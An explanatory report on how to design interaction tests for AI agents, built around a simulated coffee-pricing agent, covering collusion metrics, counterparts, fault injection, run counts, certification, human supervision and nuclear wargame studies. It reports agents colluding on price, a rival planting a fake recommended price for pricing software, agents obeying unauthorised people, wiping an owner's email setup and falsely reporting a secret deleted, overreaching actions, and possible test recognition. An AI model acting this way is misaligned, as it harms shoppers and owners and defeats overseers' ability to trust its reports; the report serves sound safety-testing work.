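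Updates are another obstacle. Aviation engineers could spend years studying the change from version 7.0 to 7.1 because aircraft kept using 7.0 in the meantime. Companies often replace a language model within months, and may change its instructions or tools every week. By ESMA's standard, many of these changes would call for a new test.

Aviation's statistical model of encounters is the hardest thing to reproduce for AI agents. Aviation had decades of radar records, and a few quantities such as height, speed and rate of turn describe most of what matters in an encounter between aircraft. There are few comparable records of language-model agents dealing with one another, and nobody knows which features of a conversation would serve the same purpose as height and speed. Testers can still invent dangerous encounters and learn how an agent fails in them, but without knowing how often such encounters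 really occur, they can't estimate how often the agent will fail after release.

Even good records would not be enough where counterparts could gain by exploiting the system. Pilots sometimes ignore TCAS, but they don't look for weaknesses in it to profit from, as suppliers might with an AI purchasing agent.

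## How is an interaction test of AI agents designed?

Without good records of how AI agents interact, testers have to choose which encounters to test, and their choices can decide the result. A developer who makes those choices after seeing the scores could make almost any agent pass. It is safer to make them before testing, in this order: the harm to look for, the counterparts, the environment, what to record, the number of runs and the pass mark. The testers then repeat the test when something important changes. The supermarket's pricing agent illustrates each step.

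### Name the harm

Testers need to specify a harmful outcome that a program could detect in the record of a run, and identify who suffers from it, because they can't score a question as broad as "Is this agent safe?" For the pricing agent, the harm might be that shoppers in one town pay more for coffee than they would if the shops competed.

Turning that into a number requires a competitive price. Suppose that each shop in a simulated town sells

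q = 1,000 − 875(p − 5) + 750(r − 5)

jars a week, where p is its own price in dollars and r is the average price at the other shops. This roughly reproduces the earlier coffee example, in which each jar costs the shop $3.00. If a shop raises its price by one cent, it gains a cent on every jar it still sells but loses its margin of p − 3 on 8.75 jars. The gain and the loss balance when q = 875(p − 3). If all the shops charge the same price, this happens at $4.25, which is the competitive benchmark.

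The testers could then count a run as a failure if the average price shoppers pay over the last 13 weeks is more than $4.68, which is 10% above the $4.25 benchmark. The formula gives only the benchmark, so somebody has to judge how far above it is too much.

Testing for a different harm means changing the simulation and the warning signs. For example, if the agent might drive a small grocer out of business by selling below cost, the simulated town needs a small grocer that can run out of money, and testers watch for low prices.

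### Choose the counterparts

Each kind of counterpart can reveal different problems.

| Counterparts | Example in the coffee test | What they can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent (self-play) | Every shop runs the same agent | Collusion between copies, correlated failures | Strangers may behave differently |
| Known fixed policies | One shop always charges $5.00, another matches the lowest price | How the agent reacts to a known strategy | Real rivals may be less predictable |
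| Rival models | Other shops run agents built on other companies' models | Behaviour among likely competitors | Testers may lack access to them |
| Hostile agents | A rival tries to trick the agent into a ruinous price | Weak points | The results don't show how often attacks happen |
| Mixed populations | Several of these at once | Effects of particular combinations | There are too many combinations to try |

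Fixed policies make results easier to explain, because testers can often calculate the best reply. For example, if every rival always charges $5.00, the agent earns the most by charging $4.57. An agent that charges $5.40 week after week is either bad at pricing or waiting for rivals to raise their prices too, and testers can find out which by checking how it reacts to other policies.

Hostile agents take more imagination to design. A rival might, for example, write in its online product listing, for pricing software to read, that the recommended price is $9.99. Testers should also check that the hostile agent stayed hostile, because a language model told to sabotage a market may drift back to cooperating, and passing a test against it would then prove little.

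The number of rivals also matters. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues compared markets with two and three DeepSeek sellers, adjusting demand to keep the competitive and monopoly prices about the same. With the usual instructions to maximise profit, adding the third seller reduced Δ, the measure of collusion, from 0.44 to 0.15. When the agents were told to collude, Δ hardly changed (from 0.61 to 0.64). Under the usual instructions, a test with three sellers would therefore have missed most of the collusion found in a market with two.

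Mixed populations soon become unmanageable. Suppose five rival shops each run one of ten models, and it doesn't matter which shop runs which. The number of possible mixes is

(14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 2,002.

If it does matter, because one shop is a discounter and another an expensive delicatessen, there are 10⁵ = 100,000. The Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing* concludes that this growth makes comprehensive testing infeasible for more than a small number of agents.

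Sampling mixes at random helps estimate the average result but is unlikely to find a single bad mix. If only one of the 2,002 mixes causes trouble, 300 random draws have a 14% chance of including it. Testing only mixes of one or two models would reduce the number of mixes to 190, but their results don't always predict what happens with more models. In Lee's experiments, the market with one seller of each model had much lower prices than the market shared by Gemini and Claude. Testers will probably do better to start with the mixes they expect in the town, use fixed policies to learn which behaviour leads to high prices, and then look for models that behave that way.

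### Melting Pot and Concordia

Researchers have already built tools for testing agents among unfamiliar partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind suite of more than 50 simulated worlds and over 250 test scenarios for agents that learn by trial and error. In some worlds the agents share a harvest, and in others they cook together or compete for territory. Developers can train their agents in a world for as long as they like, but the agents meet some of the other players for the first time in the test.

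The agents under test are the focal population, and the unfamiliar players are the background population. In **resident mode** the focal agents are in the majority, and in **visitor mode** they are in the minority. In a town with six shops, a resident test might put the chain's agent in four of them, and a visitor test might put it in one.

A pricing agent needs both a visitor test and a test in which many sellers use it. A visitor test shows how the agent copes with an established market, but a single agent may have too little influence to reveal what would happen if many shops bought it. Riemer and colleagues found a sign of this when they altered the internal activity of their DeepSeek agents to make them more or less collusive. In markets with three sellers, the strength of the change correlated with Δ at 0.91 when they altered all three agents. When they altered only one, the correlation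 was 0.49, which could have been due to chance. Google DeepMind (2021) lists a similar idea among Melting Pot's aims, a "universalisation test" of what would happen if everyone behaved like the agent.

Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the focal agents, known as the focal per-capita return. For a pricing agent, the natural reward is profit, which leads to a problem in the six-shop town:

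| Prices | Agent's weekly profit | Average rival's weekly profit | Average price shoppers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six shops charge $4.25 | $1,367 | $1,367 | $4.25 |
| The agent charges $4.60, the rivals $5.00 | $2,160 | $1,880 | $4.91 |
| All six shops charge $5.40 | $2,280 | $2,280 | $5.40 |

The main score would rank the last row first, although it is the worst for shoppers. Agapiou and colleagues also suggest measuring the background players' reward, to see whether the focal agents harm others, and how equally the background players share it. Neither measure would detect the harm to shoppers, because the rivals also profit from high prices and the shoppers are part of the demand formula, not players. The testers would have to add shoppers as players or measure the price.

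Concordia, also from Google DeepMind, is a library for simulations in which language-model agents talk and act. A "game master" decides the results of their actions. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that used the library. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for five kinds of situation, including haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams wrote only the software around it, such as memory and planning.

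The teams developed their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 unseen scenarios, changing the setting, the number of players and the partners, again in resident and visitor modes. They ranked the agents with Elo, the rating system from chess, and had the best play each other to decide the winner.

The average agent scored 0.426, where 1 is the highest score possible in each scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Several teams said their agents had done markedly better on the public scenarios, possibly because they had tuned the agents to them. That risk is a good reason to keep test scenarios secret. The low average is weaker evidence about today's agents, since it comes from one small model that is more than two years old.

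Testers could borrow the contest's separation of public and hidden scenarios, but they would need different scores. An Elo rating only measures agents relative to each other, so an agent can rank first and still perform badly. The contest was also designed to reward cooperation, whereas a test of rival shops is meant to detect cooperation on price as a harm.

Both tools have changed since those reports. The contest ran on Concordia 1.8.9, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0* describes version 2.0 as a more robust successor. According to Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026), the library reached version 2.4.0 in March 2026 and can now run agents that don't take turns. It has included a component for markets with buyers and sellers since August 2025. Melting Pot has changed less. In September 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms still listed a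 version from December 2024 as the latest.

### Build the environment

The Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* recommends simulating the whole system: the agents, the surroundings that respond to them, the channels between them and any controls on what they can do. For the coffee test, that means simulating a town with a demand formula, wholesale prices and several shops. The chain's agent should have the same model, instructions, tools and price limits as it will have after release, and should see rivals' prices with the same delay.

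A formula should calculate the sales, because nobody could work out the competitive price if a language model generated the number of jars sold. Concordia's game master can be a language model, which is useful for judging whether a speech persuades a village elder.

The agents also need private information. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) put each agent in a separate container with its own files and passwords, and let the agents communicate only through a message system. In the coffee test, a rival's wholesale costs should be as hard to discover as they are in real life.

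The same study shows that a task's wording can strongly affect a test's result. Agents that could look up every other agent often contacted none unless the task named something that another agent had. If the testers want to know whether the pricing agent will message a rival about prices, its instructions shouldn't mention that it can. They should also leave out any warning that the agent won't be given after release.

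Starting prices and the length of a run can also affect the result. The 300 periods that Riemer and colleagues used would cover nearly six years if prices were set weekly. The coffee test might run for 104 weeks, starting at $4.25 in some runs and at the town's current price of $5.00 in others. If the agents stay wherever they start, only the runs that start at $5.00 will fail.

More detail doesn't always make a simulation more accurate. *Risk Analysis Techniques* warns that a complex simulation may look like a realistic town but be hard to match to any particular one. The testers can deal with some of this uncertainty by trying several versions of the demand formula and recalculating the benchmark for each.

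### Break things on purpose

Ordinary runs may never include the conditions under which an agent fails. In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a fault and watch how the system responds. *Risk Analysis Techniques* suggests interrupting communication, disabling tools, changing the environment without warning and adding a malfunctioning agent.

In the simulated town, the testers might:

- freeze the feed of rivals' prices for three weeks
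- make one rival's coffee appear to cost $0.50 instead of $5.00
- let new prices reach only half of the chain's shelf labels
- replace a rival's agent with one that raises its price by 27% every day.

Suppose the price feed freezes in one run out of 200. Among 300 ordinary runs, the testers would expect to see this only once or twice. If they freeze it deliberately in 100 runs and 30 of them fail, they can estimate how much this fault adds to the overall failure rate:

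1/200 × 30/100 = 0.15%.

Like importance sampling in aviation, this requires an estimate of how often the fault happens, which the chain might get from its maintenance records. The chain won't have an estimate for a new kind of trick by a rival, but the 30% figure is still useful then because it shows that the agent needs a safeguard, such as refusing to change prices when the feed is old.

Besides switching agents off, testers should delay one agent at a time by different amounts to catch timing faults like the one behind the Amazon Web Services outage.

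### Decide what to record

Testers have to record outcomes for the tested agent, the whole group and third parties. In the coffee test, these are the chain's profit, the shops' combined profit and the price shoppers pay. Testers should also keep every price, message, note and tool call, because they may later want to measure something they hadn't thought of.

Shekkizhar and colleagues show why grading only the final outcome isn't enough. Their October 2026 analysis covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, on tasks ranging from legal work to contract negotiations. They graded the runs at three levels.

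| Level | What it covers | In the coffee test |
|---|---|---|
| Environment (L0) | What the computer logs show happened | Which prices the agent read and set |
| Result (L1) | Whether the finished work is correct | Whether shoppers paid more than $4.68 |
| Conduct (L2) | How each agent behaved towards others and for its own side | Whether it revealed costs, lied or proposed a price to a rival |

In one run, a client and a supplier negotiated compensation for a service failure. Both filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks of the result. But the supplier's agent scored 4 out of 10 because it had revealed confidential information about the cause of the failure.

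The environment logs helped separate lies from mistakes. In several cases, an agent reported that nobody had provided a document, although another agent had it and would have supplied it on request. Someone reading only the report couldn't tell whether the agent was lying, but the logs showed that it had never asked. Gaps in the logs, however, can make an honest agent appear to have invented something.

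Results can also look correct and still be poor. In 73 of 175 valid contract negotiations, both sides filed matching contracts even though a different deal would have created more value. The researchers relied heavily on automatic tagging, with people checking the important cases. They say the study shows which failures occur, not how common they are.

Coffee prices could be high even if the agents behave well. At L2, the testers would see nothing wrong with an agent that silently follows its rival up to $5.40, so they still need to check the price.

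A language model can grade the agents' conduct across thousands of messages, but *Risk Analysis Techniques* advises checking a sample of its grades against human grades. The testers should repeat that check if they change the task, the agents or the grading model.

### Set the number of runs

Agents may behave differently each time a test is run, so one run without a failure is weak evidence that failures are rare. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%. After 300 runs without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

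If none of n test runs fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Testers therefore need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.1%. In a test of 300 runs, a single failure raises the limit from 1% to 1.6%, and the testers would need about 470 runs with only one failure to bring it back to 1%.

The independent unit is the whole market run. Six agents setting prices for 104 weeks make 624 decisions, but each responds to the others and to earlier weeks, so the testers can't count them as 624 separate tests. Suppose they simulate ten towns with 30 shops each, and no town fails. They have watched 300 agents but only ten independent markets. The upper limit on the failure rate is

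1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%.

The same applies to averages. In the experiments by Riemer and colleagues, 20 runs with two agents and 300 periods produced 12,000 prices. The researchers correctly based their uncertainty range on the 20 runs, and estimated the average price at $1.669, plus or minus seven cents. Because this range shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, narrowing it to plus or minus one cent would take 49 times as many runs, or 980.

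Even separate runs share the simulation's assumptions, so if the demand formula is wrong, adding to the 300 runs won't help. *Risk Analysis Techniques* suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, with a larger factor for a less trustworthy simulation. The testers should apply the factor to the upper limit on the failure rate, since three times an observed rate of zero is still zero. A limit of 1% and a factor of three give 3%, or up to 15 towns with overpriced coffee if the chain operates in 500. The factor of three is a judgement, so the figure of 15 is no more reliable than that choice.

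Testing several mixes of rivals takes more runs per mix than testing one. If the testers try 20 mixes and want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in every one, 300 runs per mix aren't enough, because any of the 20 could pass by luck. A standard correction lowers the allowed chance of error for each mix from 5% to 0.25%, which requires about 600 runs per mix without a failure. That makes 12,000 runs and about 7.5 million pricing decisions, which would cost $75,000 at an assumed one cent per decision. Running all 2,002 mixes only 300 times each would cost about $3.7 million.

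### Fix the pass mark

The testers should write down the pass mark before they see any results. For the coffee test, it might have three conditions:

- No run fails in any of the chosen mixes, with enough runs to put the upper limit below 1%.
- The average price in each mix is within 10% of the competitive price, so between $3.83 and $4.68.
- The agent never proposes a price to a rival.

The second condition has a lower limit, even though shoppers benefit from cheap coffee, because Riemer and colleagues want agents to reach competitive results through rational pricing and not merely to avoid high profits. When they told DeepSeek agents to avoid collusion, Δ fell but shoppers paid more. An agent that prices too low may also be behaving erratically, and its behavior could later change.

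The third condition is a veto, which no other result can outweigh. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses vetoes because averages can hide a serious failure. The framework grades AI systems from 0 to 4 on eight qualities. A system that scores 4 on seven of them and 0 on safety averages 3.5, halfway between "good" and "excellent". Raza, Radwan and colleagues therefore report all eight grades with uncertainty ranges, and anyone who wants an average must declare and justify the weights before scoring.

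The thresholds in Raza and colleagues' framework wouldn't suit every agent. A system gets 0 for safety if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe, so one with 19% would avoid the automatic 0. That limit is far too lenient for an agent that sets prices every week. Raza and colleagues say the framework still needs testing in real settings.

The testers also have to decide how to treat an agent that is imperfect but better than the current system. Shoppers in the example already pay $5.00. If the new agent lowers the price to $4.80, it fails against the competitive benchmark but saves them 20 cents. The agent would pass under aviation's standard, which compares a new system with the one it replaces. The chain could report both comparisons. A regulator might reasonably accept the improvement in a town where prices are already high, but not in one where they are close to $4.25.

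Passing a test is weak evidence that an agent is reliable if the developer can keep retrying. An agent that fails in 1% of runs has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure. If the developer tries 20 slightly different versions of the instructions, all with that same failure rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. The developer can use one set of runs to choose a version, but needs a new set to test it.

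### Move from simulation to a pilot

An agent that passes in simulation can move to a sandbox, a closed copy of the working environment where its actions have no outside effect. In the sandbox, the chain's agent would use the company's real pricing software, with real wholesale prices and the usual approval steps, but its prices would not be used in stores and its rivals would still be simulated. This stage can reveal faults that the simulated town left out, such as a tool that rounds $4.249 to $4.20.

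A pilot is a small release with real consequences. The chain might use the agent for coffee alone in ten towns for six months, with strict price limits and a person who can switch it off. Ten towns are better than ten shops in one town, because shops in the same town belong to the same market. Even if no town has a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 26%, so the pilot is more useful for checking the simulation's assumptions. If the simulated rivals matched 60% of price rises and the real ones match 20%, the testers should correct the simulation and run it again before expanding.

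Pilots can be misleading in other ways. *Risk Analysis Techniques* points out that people often supervise a pilot more closely than the full release, which can hide problems. The rivals in the ten towns may also not have pricing agents yet. If so, the pilot can't reveal effects that appear only once they do, such as the higher margins at the German petrol stations.

The last stage is full release with monitoring. Before each stage, the chain should write down what result would stop the expansion, as it did for the simulation.

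### Decide what the result covers

A pass on an interaction test applies to the agent and conditions that the testers tried. Riemer and colleagues propose requiring companies to get a certificate before AI agents make decisions in markets, and they set out four principles for the certification test.

1. **The tests are secret and change often.** Otherwise developers can tune their agents to pass them.
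2. **Testers measure outcomes.** They use the prices and profits an agent achieves, and disregard its stated intentions and reasoning.
3. **The counterparts are diverse.** They include copies of the agent as well as policies that the testers know to be collusive or competitive.
4. **The certificate applies to a fixed prompt template.** Adding instructions, training the model further or altering its internal activity makes the certificate void.

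The proposal is an outline that does not specify how many runs to do, what value of Δ is acceptable or who supplies the counterparts. An agent might also recognise the test and behave better than usual.

Riemer and colleagues distinguish narrow certificates from broad ones. A narrow certificate might cover one product, prompt, price range and region, such as this chain's coffee in one part of the country, while a broad one might cover a model in many uses. Narrow certificates are easier to justify but impractical for a supermarket with thousands of products. A broad certificate saves work but depends on the agent behaving similarly in untested situations.

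The researchers think that altering a model's internal activity might make broad certificates possible. Using data from a single pricing game, they brought the DeepSeek agents' average price down to $1.494, close to the competitive price of $1.473, and the method also worked on most of the Qwen models they tested. When prices were ten times as large, altering both agents still clearly affected Δ, but the effect on the average price was no longer statistically significant. A certificate for $5 coffee might therefore not be safe to extend to $50 whisky. They also note that a company could easily undo the alteration after getting its certificate, unless the certified version is hard to modify.

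### Run it again after changes

According to *Risk Analysis Techniques*, if the prompt's wording changes or the agent gets a new tool, "one is effectively testing a different agent". Garra's pricing experiments support this, because a few lines in the instructions changed the outcome.

Repeating all 12,000 runs after every small edit would be expensive, so the chain could agree in advance how much to repeat. It might rerun only the three mixes in which prices came closest to the limit if one sentence changed, but the whole test if the model changed. The old and new versions should face the same rivals, starting prices and changes in demand, so that less of the difference between their results is due to chance.

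The testers can also use the original test to check how small edits to the instructions might affect the agent. They could write five versions of the instructions that mean the same thing and run each one. If all five give prices near $4.25, a sixth version is less likely to give a very different price. If one gives $5.40, the agent is too sensitive to wording for the testers to rely on the other four results.

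Some changes happen outside the chain's control, as when the shop across the road replaces its own agent. The fixed prompt template doesn't cover this, and the chain may not know about it. The chain can watch for signs in the market, such as a rival that starts matching price rises within a day instead of a week, then add a counterpart that behaves this way and rerun the test.

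## How are people included in the tests?

The simulated town uses a demand formula in place of shoppers. This leaves out behavior such as disputing a bill, misreading a label or talking an agent into a refund. Testers who want to study how agents handle such behavior need people, or something that behaves like them. People can play three roles around an agent, and each requires a different experiment.

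| Role | Example | What testers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Customer or citizen | A shopper demands a refund | Outcomes with cooperative, confused and hostile people |
| Operator or supervisor | A manager approves or blocks price changes | The person alone, the agent alone, and both together |
| Decision-maker taking advice | A minister reads an agent's options in a crisis | Decisions with good advice, with bad advice and with none |

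### Customers, strangers and attackers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six agents in a live laboratory for two weeks early in the year. Each agent had an owner, its own computer, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and a memory it could edit. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers, and were openly invited to try to break them.

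Many of the failures concerned authority. The agents carried out most requests from people who had no right to instruct them, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it. In other failures, the agents' actions were out of proportion to the problem. An agent that had no tool for deleting a single email reset its owner's email setup to protect a stranger's secret, then reported the secret deleted even though the message was still in the mailbox. Two agents told to answer each other's messages kept going for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens (word fragments), but nothing in their instructions would have stopped them.

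Now that these failures are known, an isolated test could include some of them, such as the indirect request for the email. Others depended on a person reacting to what the agent did. One agent had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them complained. The researcher rejected each remedy and asked for a larger one, until the agent had deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the chat server. A script could include the first complaint, but the later demands depended on what the agent had just conceded.

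A case study like this can prove that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, which Shapira and colleagues didn't set out to measure. They describe eleven failures and five attempts that the agents resisted, but 11 out of 16 is not a failure rate, because the researchers selected the cases and attackers keep trying until something works. The agents also had unusually broad powers, including unrestricted control of their own computers, which most companies would presumably not grant.

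Supervision also failed once in the laboratory. An owner saw two agents replying to each other, mistook the exchange for an endless loop and shut one of them down, although a person had been prompting them every few messages.

### Supervisors who approve too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in aviation and medical diagnosis, and notes that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

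*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an August experiment in which volunteers supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. When people decided on each request as it came up, they approved 40% of the overreaching actions (96 of 238). Another group first wrote four permission rules, which then decided some requests automatically. That group approved 67% of the overreaching actions that the rules left for people to decide. The rules had already filtered out some of the actions, so the two percentages don't show that writing rules made people careless. But among the first 94 participants, the group with rules also blocked a smaller share of the overreach overall, by 25 percentage points.

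The 40% figure may well be optimistic. More than a third of the actions in the experiment were bad, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A manager who sees one bad price change in a thousand has much less reason to do so.

Approval is only part of the job, since a supervisor can also notice a problem too late. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of such failures, includes agents that hand back control only after the consequences have begun, and agents that carry on after the user tries to interrupt. Suppose a share e of an agent's actions is harmful, the supervisor approves a share a of those, and a share l of the rest is stopped too late. The share of all actions that does harm is then

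e × [a + (1 − a) × l].

With e = 5%, a = 40% and l = 25%, the result is 5% × 0.55 = 2.75%, so the supervisor has prevented 45% of the harm. Testers should also count the good actions that the supervisor blocks, because otherwise a supervisor who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

Asking supervisors how attentive they were can't replace measuring their attention. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people could describe times when they had stopped checking an AI's work, but they often hadn't noticed at the time. The researchers then had 36 programmers oversee a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no outward sign. They recorded the programmers' eye movements and physical signals as well as the results. The hidden errors matter most for a test, because a visible failure alerts even an inattentive supervisor.

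### The person and the agent together

A good agent and a good supervisor don't necessarily work well together. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In the first, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient care but took longer, and didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. The third, from 2026, found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but the pair was again not clearly better than the AI alone.

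Tests need to compare the doctor and AI working together with both the AI alone and the doctor alone. A company that tested only the AI would have overestimated the first pair, while one that compared only doctors with and without AI would have missed that the doctors might be adding little. *AI Consilium* also warns that results differ between models and types of case, so a finding about diagnosis may not carry over to a control room.

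AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a hypothetical nuclear plant that has cut its staff because an AI system now filters the alarms. The system classes a slow fall in coolant pressure as harmless, and the engineer on duty doesn't learn of it until other equipment starts to fail. This suggests a good experiment, in which one group of operators gets all the alarms and another gets only the filtered ones. Testers would plant the same slow fault for both groups and time how long each takes to act. The second group should be only as large as the staff the plant plans to keep. Testers should also include conflicting instructions, like those the Tupolev's crew received before the Überlingen collision.

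### Language models in simulated crises

Governments can't start a crisis to test how an agent would advise them, so researchers use games. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models run invented countries, and all five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the worst, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). It was also the only one not trained on human feedback, so it is a poor guide to the models a government would use now.

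In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the best-known study of that year, three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

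Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself. The table shows the number of appearances in which each model reached each level, calculated from Payne's percentages.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use or above | Threat of strategic strike or above | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
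| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

In Payne's results, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and posturing, in 95% of games. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, said instead that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. In the second column of figures, a model that only threatened a strategic strike would count as having passed the tactical level, because Payne's scale ranks that threat above the actual use of tactical weapons.

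The last column is the most misleading, because a reader who looked only at the table would rank GPT-5.2 as the most dangerous model even though it never chose full nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. Both of GPT-5.2's nuclear wars happened this way, after it had chosen less extreme actions. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's charts count these accidents as the models' own behaviour, though Payne does explain them in the text.

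The effect of deadlines is more useful to a tester. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. A tester who ran only open-ended games would have thought the model restrained. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. A cleaner test would run the same storyline with and without a deadline.

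### Do games without real stakes tell us anything?

Nobody dies in these games, and the models may respond to them as games. *Trigger-Happy AI?*, a blog post, argues that Payne's results are unsurprising because one side's gain was the other's loss and the survival of the planet didn't count. Some evidence suggests that the framing matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

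The rules can also make a model cautious. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes an exercise in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers in a dispute over a drilling platform near Svalbard. Over five turns it used export bans, made-up legal claims and staged video, but it never made a nuclear threat. Experts on Russia found it coherent but too rational. Its instructions included a penalty for escalation, which Wolfe thinks partly explains the caution. The model was also older than Payne's, and this was one game with no human team playing Russia for comparison. In an exercise about Taiwan, the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* reports that the people raised the stakes while the AI played defensively.

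Human players don't face real stakes in a wargame either, so giving people and models the same rules answers part of the objection about stakes. Real danger might still change people's choices and a model's to different degrees. A game can show that a model's behaviour changes with a deadline, an instruction or an opponent, but the rate at which the model launches missiles in the game is very weak evidence of the rate in a real crisis.

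### Advice to a decision-maker

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An agent is therefore more likely to advise a leader than to replace one. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice that models give. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

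In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. All five answers to the same prompt agreed in only 43% of cases, so a leader who asks a model once may get different advice by asking again. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, which could account for some of the disagreement, but a reliable adviser's recommendation shouldn't depend on the order of the options.

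This test is isolated because no opponent reacts. It would miss a danger that SIPRI's researchers describe, in which one state's cyberattack agent and another's defence agent each learn that aggression works and drive each other into a conflict. Payne's games include an opponent that reacts, but neither study includes a person who hears the advice and decides whether to follow it.

In a crisis exercise described by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), decision-makers treated the AI as one adviser among several. They wanted to know the reasons for its recommendations and to compare them with the views of the human experts in the room. That is reassuring, but people may behave differently when they are tired and have only minutes to decide. A stronger experiment would randomly assign teams to receive sound advice, subtly wrong advice or no advice from the AI, and give some teams a deadline. If the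 teams with wrong advice did worse than those with none, the agent's advice would have harmed decisions that people still made themselves.

### Can simulated people replace real ones?

Language models can play customers at almost any hour for a few cents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, with the same agent. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start, objected less when things went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably.

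*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a developer that relied on them might not discover that its agent served these speakers badly.

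Checking the simulators is also difficult. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) applied four existing sets of checks to a simulated user that gave one agent undeservedly good feedback. None detected the favouritism, although it changed how the agents ranked.

Simulated shoppers may not choose as people do. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between pairs of products in a web shop, in more than 80,000 trials. They varied the products' ratings, prices and order, and sometimes added a nudge, such as a line calling a product a best seller. Thirty people made 50 choices each between the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

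| Who chose | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |

If two coffees differed only in their ratings, about 525 of 1,000 people would buy the better-rated one, compared with about 809 of 1,000 copies of GPT-5. A pricing agent tested on those copies would learn to give ratings far too much weight.

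The finding is best supported for ratings, where 16 of the 17 models reacted more strongly than people. Nine of the 17 reacted less than people to nudges in these ordinary pairs. Nudges had much larger effects on most models when ratings and prices were identical, but no people took that version of the test. With only 30 people, the human effects of rating and price were statistically indistinguishable from zero, so any exact ratio of model to human effects would be unreliable.

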